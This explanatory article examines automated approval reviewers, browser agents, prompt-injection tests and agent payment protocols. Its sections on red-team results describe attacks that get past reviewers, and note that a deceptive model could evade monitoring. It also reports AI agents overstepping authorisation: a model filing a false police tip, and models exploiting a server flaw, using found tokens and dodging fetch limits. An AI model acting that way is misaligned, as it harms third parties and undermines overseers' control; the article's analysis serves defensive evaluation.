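Codex's reviewer runs only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the usual triggers: running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted folders, opening a new website in the browser, or using a connected app that requires approval. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

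A separate agent then judges the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the jobs are separated because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, given what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage.

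If the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. While the agent works on one user message, Codex interrupts it after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Codex's reviewer reads much more than Claude Code's does. It gets the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In principle, it could look up who owns job abc123. The drawback is that it reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written. Anthropic's comparison favoured withholding that text, but it tested Anthropic's own reviewer on Anthropic's own cases, so the result may not hold for a reviewer that can look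 things up.

Claude Code and Codex also leave different actions unreviewed. A shell command that deletes half the project folder would normally go to the reviewer in Claude Code, but in Codex it can run unreviewed because it never leaves the sandbox. Codex operators therefore depend heavily on where the sandbox boundary lies. OpenAI advises operators who get too many routine review requests to adjust the boundary narrowly, for example by adding one scratch folder, before instructing the reviewer to approve such requests.

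### The companies' own figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before launch and published results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

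The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. This tradeoff is deliberate, because users would soon go back to running with no checks if the tool blocked one in twelve harmless calls.

The 17% is the most relevant of these numbers but also the least certain. It is about 9 actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well also be the hardest for an automated reviewer to catch.

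Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the 0.4% false alarm rate include the file reads and edits that never reach the reviewer. If they do, the rate among the actions the reviewer judges is higher than 0.4%.

OpenAI's main figures measure how often agents interrupt users. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents its own staff used, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

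Trębacz and colleagues measured accuracy on synthetic cases because dangerous requests are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It scored 96.1% on the hard part of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents. That scoring is generous because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even if that action was not the harmful one.

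The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms, because users also approve most dangerous commands.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that also sells monitoring for agents, worked with Anthropic to test auto mode. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones the reviewer missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

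Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the held-back ones are better evidence. On those, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the known cases. But Anthropic didn't publish the false alarm rate before and after, so the stronger reviewer may simply block more. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

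### What the rates mean over 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 actions to the reviewer, and 100 of them are dangerous. With Anthropic's launch rates, the outcome would be roughly this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 400 |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 |

The reviewer blocks about 483 actions, and only 83 of those blocks, or one in six, are justified. Its false alarm rate is very low, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. A needless block does little harm, because the agent reads the reason and usually finds another way. The 17 dangerous actions that the reviewer misses cause the damage, and they don't appear in the log of blocked actions. Someone reading only that log would see mostly needless blocks and might want to loosen the rules.

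The fast filter alone would have let about 7 dangerous actions through and blocked about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage avoids about 8,100 of those needless blocks but misses about 10 more dangerous actions. That trade is well worth making for edits to a test copy, but it may not be for commands that touch customer records, because the rates don't measure how much harm a missed action would do. If the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's tester study carried over, people would have let through about 86 of the 100 dangerous actions.

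The 100 dangerous actions are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer would miss about 2, and with 1,000 it would miss 170, while the number of needless blocks would barely change. To predict how many dangerous actions will get through, an operator therefore needs to know both the reviewer's miss rate and roughly how often the agent attempts such actions. Halving the number of attempts reduces misses as much as halving the miss rate.

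The example also treats each dangerous action as a single attempt, but an agent can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty almost always. Real attempts aren't independent, since the reviewer will tend to judge similar commands alike, but the added risk from repeated attempts explains why both companies stop an agent after repeated refusals. It also makes Anthropic's decision to let unattended runs continue past the limit harder to justify. Ending a long job over a few false alarms is annoying, but nobody is watching those runs to catch a dangerous action that the reviewer misses.

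### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that a deletion, infrastructure change, or force-push (which overwrites a branch's shared history) was dangerous. It then found something in the conversation that resembled approval and didn't check whether it covered the action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting history. In another, the user had approved a similar action once before.

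The developer with the discount bug could easily cause the same error by writing "fix this and get it out today". Deploying the fix would serve that request, but the developer may have expected a colleague to look at the change first, and there is no way to tell from the message.

Under auto mode's rules, a general request doesn't count as consent. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, but naming the branch as well does. One approval normally covers one action. Prohibitions are easier to give. "Wait until I review before deploying" blocks deployment until the user withdraws it, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. However, the reviewer gets these prohibitions by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, which can remove them. Anthropic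 therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

The reviewer doesn't always apply the rule, even when its instructions state it. In March, Anthropic reported that it had tried rewording the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. A reviewer that interprets consent more strictly also blocks actions that users did want.

The agent is prone to the same error. Qu and colleagues found that every model they compared overstepped more often when prompts no longer spelled out what was allowed, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. A vague request therefore makes the agent more likely to go too far, and probably makes the reviewer more likely to approve it. If both fail on the same requests, together they protect less than their separate error rates suggest. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the meaning of user authorisation among the problems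 that developers of such reviewers still have to solve, especially for jobs that run for hours or days after the user's last message.

### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) directly targeted this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four routine chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they could match and how much was at stake. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system full of similarly named jobs, some of which the user had no right to cancel. A fixed policy determined which items each request authorised.

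Claude Code in auto mode attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. A large part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which never go to the reviewer. Among the 160 reviewed actions, the reviewer missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (31.9%).

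The 81% probably overstates the risk for most projects. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, so an agent could cancel a job by editing a list. In an ordinary software project, editing a file doesn't cancel anything. But some teams keep the settings for their live infrastructure in the repository, and for them the unreviewed second tier is a real gap. Keeping records in project files doesn't affect the 70.3%, which counts only actions the reviewer judged.

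Auto mode's overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7% when a request concerned production or shared systems, but the share of legitimate actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode also let through more of the unauthorised actions when a request named a single item (94.4%) than when the request covered a wide range (77.6%), although the mix of chores explains part of that difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer judges commands by how risky they look, without checking whether the item affected belongs to the user. That check would require reading the system's state, which auto mode's design mostly rules out.

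This single test used one agent model, one run per request, and the April version of the reviewer. An AI judge classified the actions and agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 that the team checked. Anthropic has since replaced the reviewing model and added rules and information, so the current rate could be quite different. Even so, the result matches Anthropic's own account of the reviewer's misses too closely to dismiss.

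*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested how often tasks ended in harm, using 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark. In these tasks, carrying out the request naively leaks a password, deletes data or does similar damage. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter. The share of tasks finished safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%, partly because more tasks ended in a refusal or a question to the user.

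Auto mode did little to prevent harm in a second benchmark, where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Of 102 tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without an approval step, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer that reads commands has little evidence of harm when the command itself is ordinary. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of these.

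Neither set of figures describes auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The test is therefore better evidence about the design than about the product. The runs with no approval also used a simpler program around the agent, which may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because most of the harm in these tasks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's reviewer would never have seen it.

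Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, with the same two models, it cut harm to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. In a standalone version of Caper, a reviewer that only predicted the effects also prevented most of the harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it saw the real effects.

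The approach looks promising for local work, though the team tested its own system and included no attacker who knew how it worked. It can't undo anything that has already left the machine, so the trial run has to happen with network access blocked. That means it can't rehearse a deployment to live servers or an email to a customer.

Adding examples to the reviewer's rules may also help. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested hosted models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. When the rules came with examples of what did and didn't break them, all 23 models compared caught more violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while its false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions.

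Improving both rates at once is unusual and suggests that some reviewers' errors come from badly written rules. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools. The test covered whether an action broke a written rule, and examples may help less in judging whether a user's loose remark authorised the action.

### Why these rates can't be ranked

Side by side, the published figures look like a league table.

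| Source | Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Apollo's retest of auto mode | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 7% | Not published |
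| Ji and colleagues | 91 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The miss rates of 9.7% for Codex's reviewer and 17% for Claude Code's don't show that Codex's is better. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, while OpenAI generated its cases, and generated dangers are often more obvious than real ones. Claude Code's reviewer missed real overeager actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic leaks. The 9.7% also excludes anything that goes wrong inside the Codex sandbox.

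The harmless actions in a test matter just as much. Anthropic measured false alarms on everyday work, where most commands are clearly allowed. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items next to each other, so even the legitimate actions looked suspicious. The same reviewer could therefore have a false-alarm rate of 31.9% on their test and 0.4% on Anthropic's. If the 31.9% rate applied to the 100,000 actions in the worked example, the reviewer would block almost 32,000 of them needlessly, and people would stop using the product.

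The rates also apply only to particular versions. At launch, auto mode's default rules blocked pushing directly to a repository's main branch, but they now allow it. Blocking such a push would have counted as correct in March but would count as an error today, even with no change in the model's ability.

A fair comparison would give the human and the automated reviewer the same dangerous and harmless actions, and report how often each approves the dangerous ones and blocks the harmless ones. An operator choosing between them can run a small version of this test with commands from its own logs. The results would be more useful to the operator than any of the published figures, because the mix of actions would match what its own agents do.

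### What neither company promises

Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. According to its March post, the reviewer's 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who was running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who was carefully reading every request. The August post, which made auto mode the default, repeats that it doesn't eliminate risk.

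OpenAI's own testers found cases in which Auto-review approved commands it should have refused. The company is working on them, but it doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions. Catching such behavior would take other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

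Guarantees have to come from parts of the system that don't depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Code, an operator can write rules that block a command or always prompt the user for approval, and these apply before the reviewer is consulted. The rules match the way a command is written, so they can miss a variant. Server-side limits are firmer. The shop could keep auto mode for the discount fix, protect the main branch so that a colleague has to approve changes to it, and keep the keys to the live servers off the developer's machine. An agent that convinced itself and the reviewer that it should deploy early would then be unable to do so.

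## Letting an agent act in a browser or on a user's screen

A coding agent can usually do its job without access to live servers, but people use a browser agent so that it can act with their own access. It clicks, types and scrolls on web pages as a person would. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, does this with the logins already open in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends it for internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals that Claude has no other way to reach.

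Suppose the shop's developer asks such an agent to answer the customers who wrote in about the discount bug. The agent needs the support inbox, the customer records and perhaps the refund page. It has all of the developer's permissions in each, since it is using the developer's session. A sandbox can confine a coding agent to one folder, but an inbox has no setting that lets an agent read and draft messages but not send them, unless its provider built one.

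The inbox also contains text written by strangers. Anthropic's example of a prompt injection is a hidden instruction in one email to forward the user's other emails to an attacker. A coding agent in a sandbox without network access couldn't send the emails even if it followed the instruction, but a browser agent needs network access to work.

Clicks are also hard to check. A shell command shows what it will run, but a click is often just a position on the screen. The same tool call can open a menu on one page and send a message on the next, so the person or model approving it has to know what is under the pointer. Version control doesn't cover other people's websites, so it can't undo actions there, such as sending an email.

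Some firm limits exist. Company administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can't download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer, and users can run it logged out. Logged-out mode is probably the closest of these to a sandbox, but it would be useless for the support inbox, which requires a login. A list of approved sites is more practical, though it doesn't protect against a hostile email in an approved inbox.

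### OpenAI: from Operator to ChatGPT Work

With few firm limits available, the first products relied on bringing the user back at risky moments. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how this worked in the company's first browser agent, released to Pro subscribers in the US that January. Operator handed control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to keep out bots), and took no screenshots while the user typed sensitive information. It was supposed to ask before finalising anything significant, such as an order or an email. On email and financial sites, it required the user to supervise it closely, which OpenAI called watch mode. It declined some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions on job applications.

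OpenAI describes most of these as behaviours it trained into Operator, and trained behaviours can fail. As a backup, a separate monitoring model could pause a task that looked suspicious.

The caution was reasonable at the time. Sherwood News reported that in OpenAI's own testing, Operator made a consequential mistake in 13 of 100 sample tasks, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. That figure is out of date, since the model is almost two years old. But a confirmation prompt wouldn't necessarily catch mistakes like these, because a user might approve an email without checking the address.

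In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, with much the same rules. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*, the agent asked permission before consequential actions, needed active supervision to send an email, and refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers. OpenAI warned that an agent signed in to a site could share the user's files or change account settings, and that its safeguards didn't remove all the risk. Atlas also paused on sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching.

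Requiring someone to watch the agent demands more of them than requiring a click, and it resembles the safety driver's job. It may also have the same problem, since people are bad at watching something that nearly always goes well.

ChatGPT Work replaced agent mode on July 9, 2026, according to Spur, a company that sells customer-messaging tools. ChatGPT Work opens a cloud browser on its own when a task needs a website, pauses for the user to sign in, and asks before making bookings or payments. If Spur is right, OpenAI's rules on passwords and money have changed little since January 2025.

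### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has loosened the limits on its browser agent much more. It began Claude in Chrome as a pilot in 2025 and opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24 of that year. The same release reduced the user's involvement by letting users approve a plan once, have Claude carry out the whole workflow within it, and schedule recurring tasks to run automatically.

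In 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available on every paid plan and added a mode in which Claude acts without approval for each step. An automated reviewer, built on the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode, checks whether actions such as opening a new site or typing into a page match what the user asked for.

As of late August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes. Besides the automatic mode, users can choose "Manually approve", in which Claude asks before it acts, or "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks its actions. The automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

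The newer panel also drops the plan that the older one shows in manual mode. Before Claude starts, that plan tells the user which sites it intends to visit and how it will approach the task, and the user can send the plan back. In the newer panel, manual mode means approving actions one at a time. This seems like a step in the wrong direction. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, so Anthropic appears to have removed the check that people review more carefully. Browser users may behave differently, but they probably don't enjoy approving every click.

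On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their default changes. Although Anthropic says it used its safety findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, the data it published with the announcement is specific to Claude Code. The test with 1,053 people, for example, covered shell commands rather than clicks on web pages.

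Google started later and has left more steps to the user. In January 2026 it added auto browse, which lets its Gemini model operate the Chrome browser. 9to5Google (2026) reported at launch that the user had to press the final button to buy something or publish a social media post. Google's *The new era of browsing* described this a little more loosely, saying that Chrome pauses and either asks for confirmation or has the user complete the step. With permission, auto browse can sign in to sites with the user's saved passwords, a step Operator left to the user.

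By August, auto browse also showed its plan for review before starting. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini may hand control to the user for some steps and "aims to" ask before taking others. Google also warns that the agent may complete a purchase without permission, add the wrong quantity to a cart, or report that a task is finished when it isn't.

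### Which steps still stop for a person

The three companies' agents don't take these steps alone, according to the most recent descriptions, from July and August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced a change to the default mode but didn't mention any change to its lists.

| Product | Steps that need the user |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Signing in; approving bookings and payments |
| Gemini in Chrome | Finalising payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts (user takes over); sending communications (user confirms) |
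| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information (user approves); purchases, new accounts, card or ID data, permanent deletions and trades (Claude refuses) |

Anthropic's rules are the strictest in some respects. Claude in Chrome won't buy anything in any mode, while the other two will take a purchase to the final step. Anthropic doesn't say whether software enforces its list of prohibited actions or whether it relies on Claude's training.

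The products differ most on sending messages. In January 2025, Operator was supposed to ask before every email and needed its user to be watching. Gemini in Chrome still aims to ask before sending one. Neither of Anthropic's lists includes sending messages, so in automatic mode a message goes to the reviewer, which will presumably allow it if it fits the request. Anthropic advises users to stay close or switch back to manual approval when the work involves money, messages sent in their name, or important files.

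For many office jobs, that exception covers most of the useful work, and it would cover the developer's replies to customers. Anthropic's typical example of an irreversible agent action was an email to a customer, so the exception does widen what an agent is permitted to do. It depends on the reviewer and on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

### Prompt-injection results

That resistance has improved a great deal. No attack in Anthropic's first test set for browser use, built for the 2025 pilot, succeeds against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the extra safeguards off. Because the set is no longer useful for comparing its models, Anthropic has replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to break the system.

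In this newer test, probes scan what Claude reads for likely injections and warn it to be suspicious, and the automated reviewer then checks what Claude tries to do. The table gives the success rate of attacks that reached the model.

| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (released in 2025) | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (released in 2025) | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
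| Opus 5 (2026) | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Probes and reviewer | 0% |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Probes and reviewer | 0.3% |

The 2025 safeguards barely helped against these attacks, though the comparison is a little unfair because the attacks are newer. Most of the improvement between the two generations came from training the model, and the new safeguards stopped the attacks that still succeeded. The Opus 4.5 rows are mainly useful for showing how exposed browser agents were a year ago, when Anthropic was already letting them run whole workflows on one approval.

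Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios. A 0.3% success rate still calls for some care, because one malicious comment on a popular page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and the rate held, about 30 would follow its instructions.

Other tests show the same trend. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though only with auto mode on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who were given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% when an automated attacker typed instructions straight into the chat. The rates were higher when attacks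 arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a browser agent. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a test comparing the two companies' agents, and published it in its August post on auto mode. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on July 17, 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters hidden instructions while doing a task, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

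Trajectory Labs ran each product both with its automated reviewer and with no approval step, a setting called Full Access in Codex.

| Agent | With automated reviewer | With no approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0 of 720 | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% (42 of 720) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The last column suggests that Anthropic's zero is mostly due to the model, though Anthropic presents it as a result for auto mode. If all three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160. The reviewer had almost nothing left to stop, and a fall from 2 to 0 could easily be chance. OpenAI's row is better evidence that an automated reviewer can stop prompt injections, because Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

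Zero successes in 720 attempts also sounds more precise than it is. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would very likely be below about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same attack on the same model aren't independent. Counting only the 72 different scenarios, a true rate of up to about 4% would be compatible with no successes.

Trajectory Labs connected both agents to Chrome through the same thin layer of commands, such as "navigate". It didn't test the safeguards built into either company's own browser extension, which provide much of the protection real users have, so Anthropic advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying model rather than a complete product. Leaving out these safeguards may matter more for OpenAI, whose models did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published,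 which could change OpenAI's score.

It isn't obvious that the test favoured Anthropic, which paid for it. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so they should, if anything, transfer better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, "max", and the Claude models only on "high". But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it trains new models on attacks that beat earlier ones, which may have prepared them for scenarios in a similar style. The gap between 0 and 42 is large enough that it's probably real, but it could be quite different on attacks tuned against both companies' models.

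The larger problem is that a fixed set of attacks can't stand in for an attacker who studies the product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote in response to the announcement that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Later in August, he shared security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on Claude Code that Rehberger says gets past auto mode 80% of the time. Both results can be true, because Anthropic's figures describe how Claude handles attacks that other people had already written, while Rehberger was free to look for a gap those attacks didn't cover.

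### Claude's actions on other people's websites

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but nobody was attacking Claude in the cases Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026, in its report on unintended actions during tests and in-house work.

The best-known case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid it to fill in a form and send it.

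On the night of July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic found out about the false tip on September 28, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic's report gives October 8. Until then the department knew nothing about the tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officers then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website's spam marking, not any Anthropic control, kept investigators from wasting time on the tip.

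The instructions in that test look a lot like Claude in Chrome's list of prohibited actions, and the false tip shows the weakness of such lists. A rule against purchases is easy to write because purchases are much the same everywhere, but submitting a form may be harmless on one page and a false statement to the police on another. A reviewer that compares each action with the request might also have missed the false tip, because the model was asked to carry out an example task and did so.

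The other cases followed a different pattern, which Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping:

- Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool hosted by a university that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map, and used them to query the server behind the map directly.
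- While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched its database without paying the fee.
- Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Each of these is an overeager action. Persistence is especially awkward for automated reviewers. A blocked agent has to distinguish a safer alternative from a way to get around the block, and Claude failed to do that here.

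Anthropic was slow to detect the cases because it was looking for more serious incidents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases surfaced in a review of transcripts that began in July, after the false tip or at about the same time. The review started with cybersecurity tests in which Claude was meant to have no internet access, and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as the security breaches it had disclosed in July and September, and turned to milder cases only after finding none. Rijo also points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can work out how often this happens.

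Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. It is also moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment and changing its training to make misbehaviour less likely. It concedes that alignment training alone isn't yet enough.

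Anthropic's new blocking tool stopped every case in the report when the company tested it on them. That is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew those cases. A better test would use cases the tool's builders hadn't seen, as Apollo did when it retested auto mode. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

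Cutting off the internet is a sensible response for a company's own tests, but customers who use Claude in a browser can't do the same. The closest they can come is to limit Claude to a short list of approved sites and to accounts that can't send, delete or pay. Anthropic's review is still running and now covers lower-risk transcripts, its staff's own use of Claude, and the training environments with internet access.

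## Giving an agent authority to spend money

The simplest protection is to keep an agent from making payments, but some people want an agent specifically to buy things. An agent that pays can choose the product, seller, price and time of purchase. A developer can let a coding agent edit files without anyone else's agreement, but a payment goes through only if the seller accepts the order and the bank approves the charge, and both want to know whether the customer asked for the purchase.

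Companies usually hand over this authority gradually. Suppose an online shop needs packing boxes. At first, the agent fills a basket and someone at the shop pays. Later, the agent places the order once that person has approved the basket and the total. Finally, the person tells the agent to keep boxes in stock for under $100 an order, and the agent buys them without asking for approval.

Letting an agent buy without approval removes a human check that may work better than most. A household makes few purchases a day, anyone can read a total, and approvers are spending their own money. Participants in Yan's experiment, which included purchases, caught far more overreach than Anthropic's testers did with shell commands, though the two set-ups differed in many other ways.

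### One purchase under a payment mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let sellers and banks check what a customer authorised. It is now at version 0.2, and its development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logins. The protocol is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records. Anyone can check the signature, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and with which card.

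AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. If the buyer is present, it would go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket with the seller. The seller signs the basket, which commits it to those goods at that price.
2. The agent asks the buyer's wallet which cards are available and picks one.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the buyer the basket and the total. The buyer approves with a fingerprint or similar, and this creates the two signed mandates.
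4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller. The seller checks that the buyer approved exactly the basket it offered, and the seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket. Both return signed receipts.

Each mandate contains a code computed from the seller's signed basket. If anyone swaps the sneakers for something else, the code no longer matches and the seller must reject the order.

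If the buyer is absent, there is no basket to sign yet, so the buyer signs conditions instead. In the sample, these are one model of sneaker, one named seller, a $200 maximum, and a one-hour time limit. AP2 calls the signed conditions open mandates. They name the agent's own signing key, so nobody else can use them. When the agent finds the sneakers, it signs the final mandates and presents them with the open ones. The seller checks the basket against the buyer's conditions, and the wallet (and sometimes the card network) checks the amount and the payee. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, so clever wording can't get around them.

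The signed record is weaker when the buyer is away, because it shows that they approved a set of conditions and that their agent judged these sneakers to fit, not that they approved paying $199 for them. The card companies see only the amount and the payee, not the goods, so in a dispute someone has to put the two mandates together. A seller that can't tell whether an order fits the conditions can refuse it until the buyer returns and approves it.

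The agent itself drafts the conditions that the buyer signs, which I think is the protocol's weakest point.

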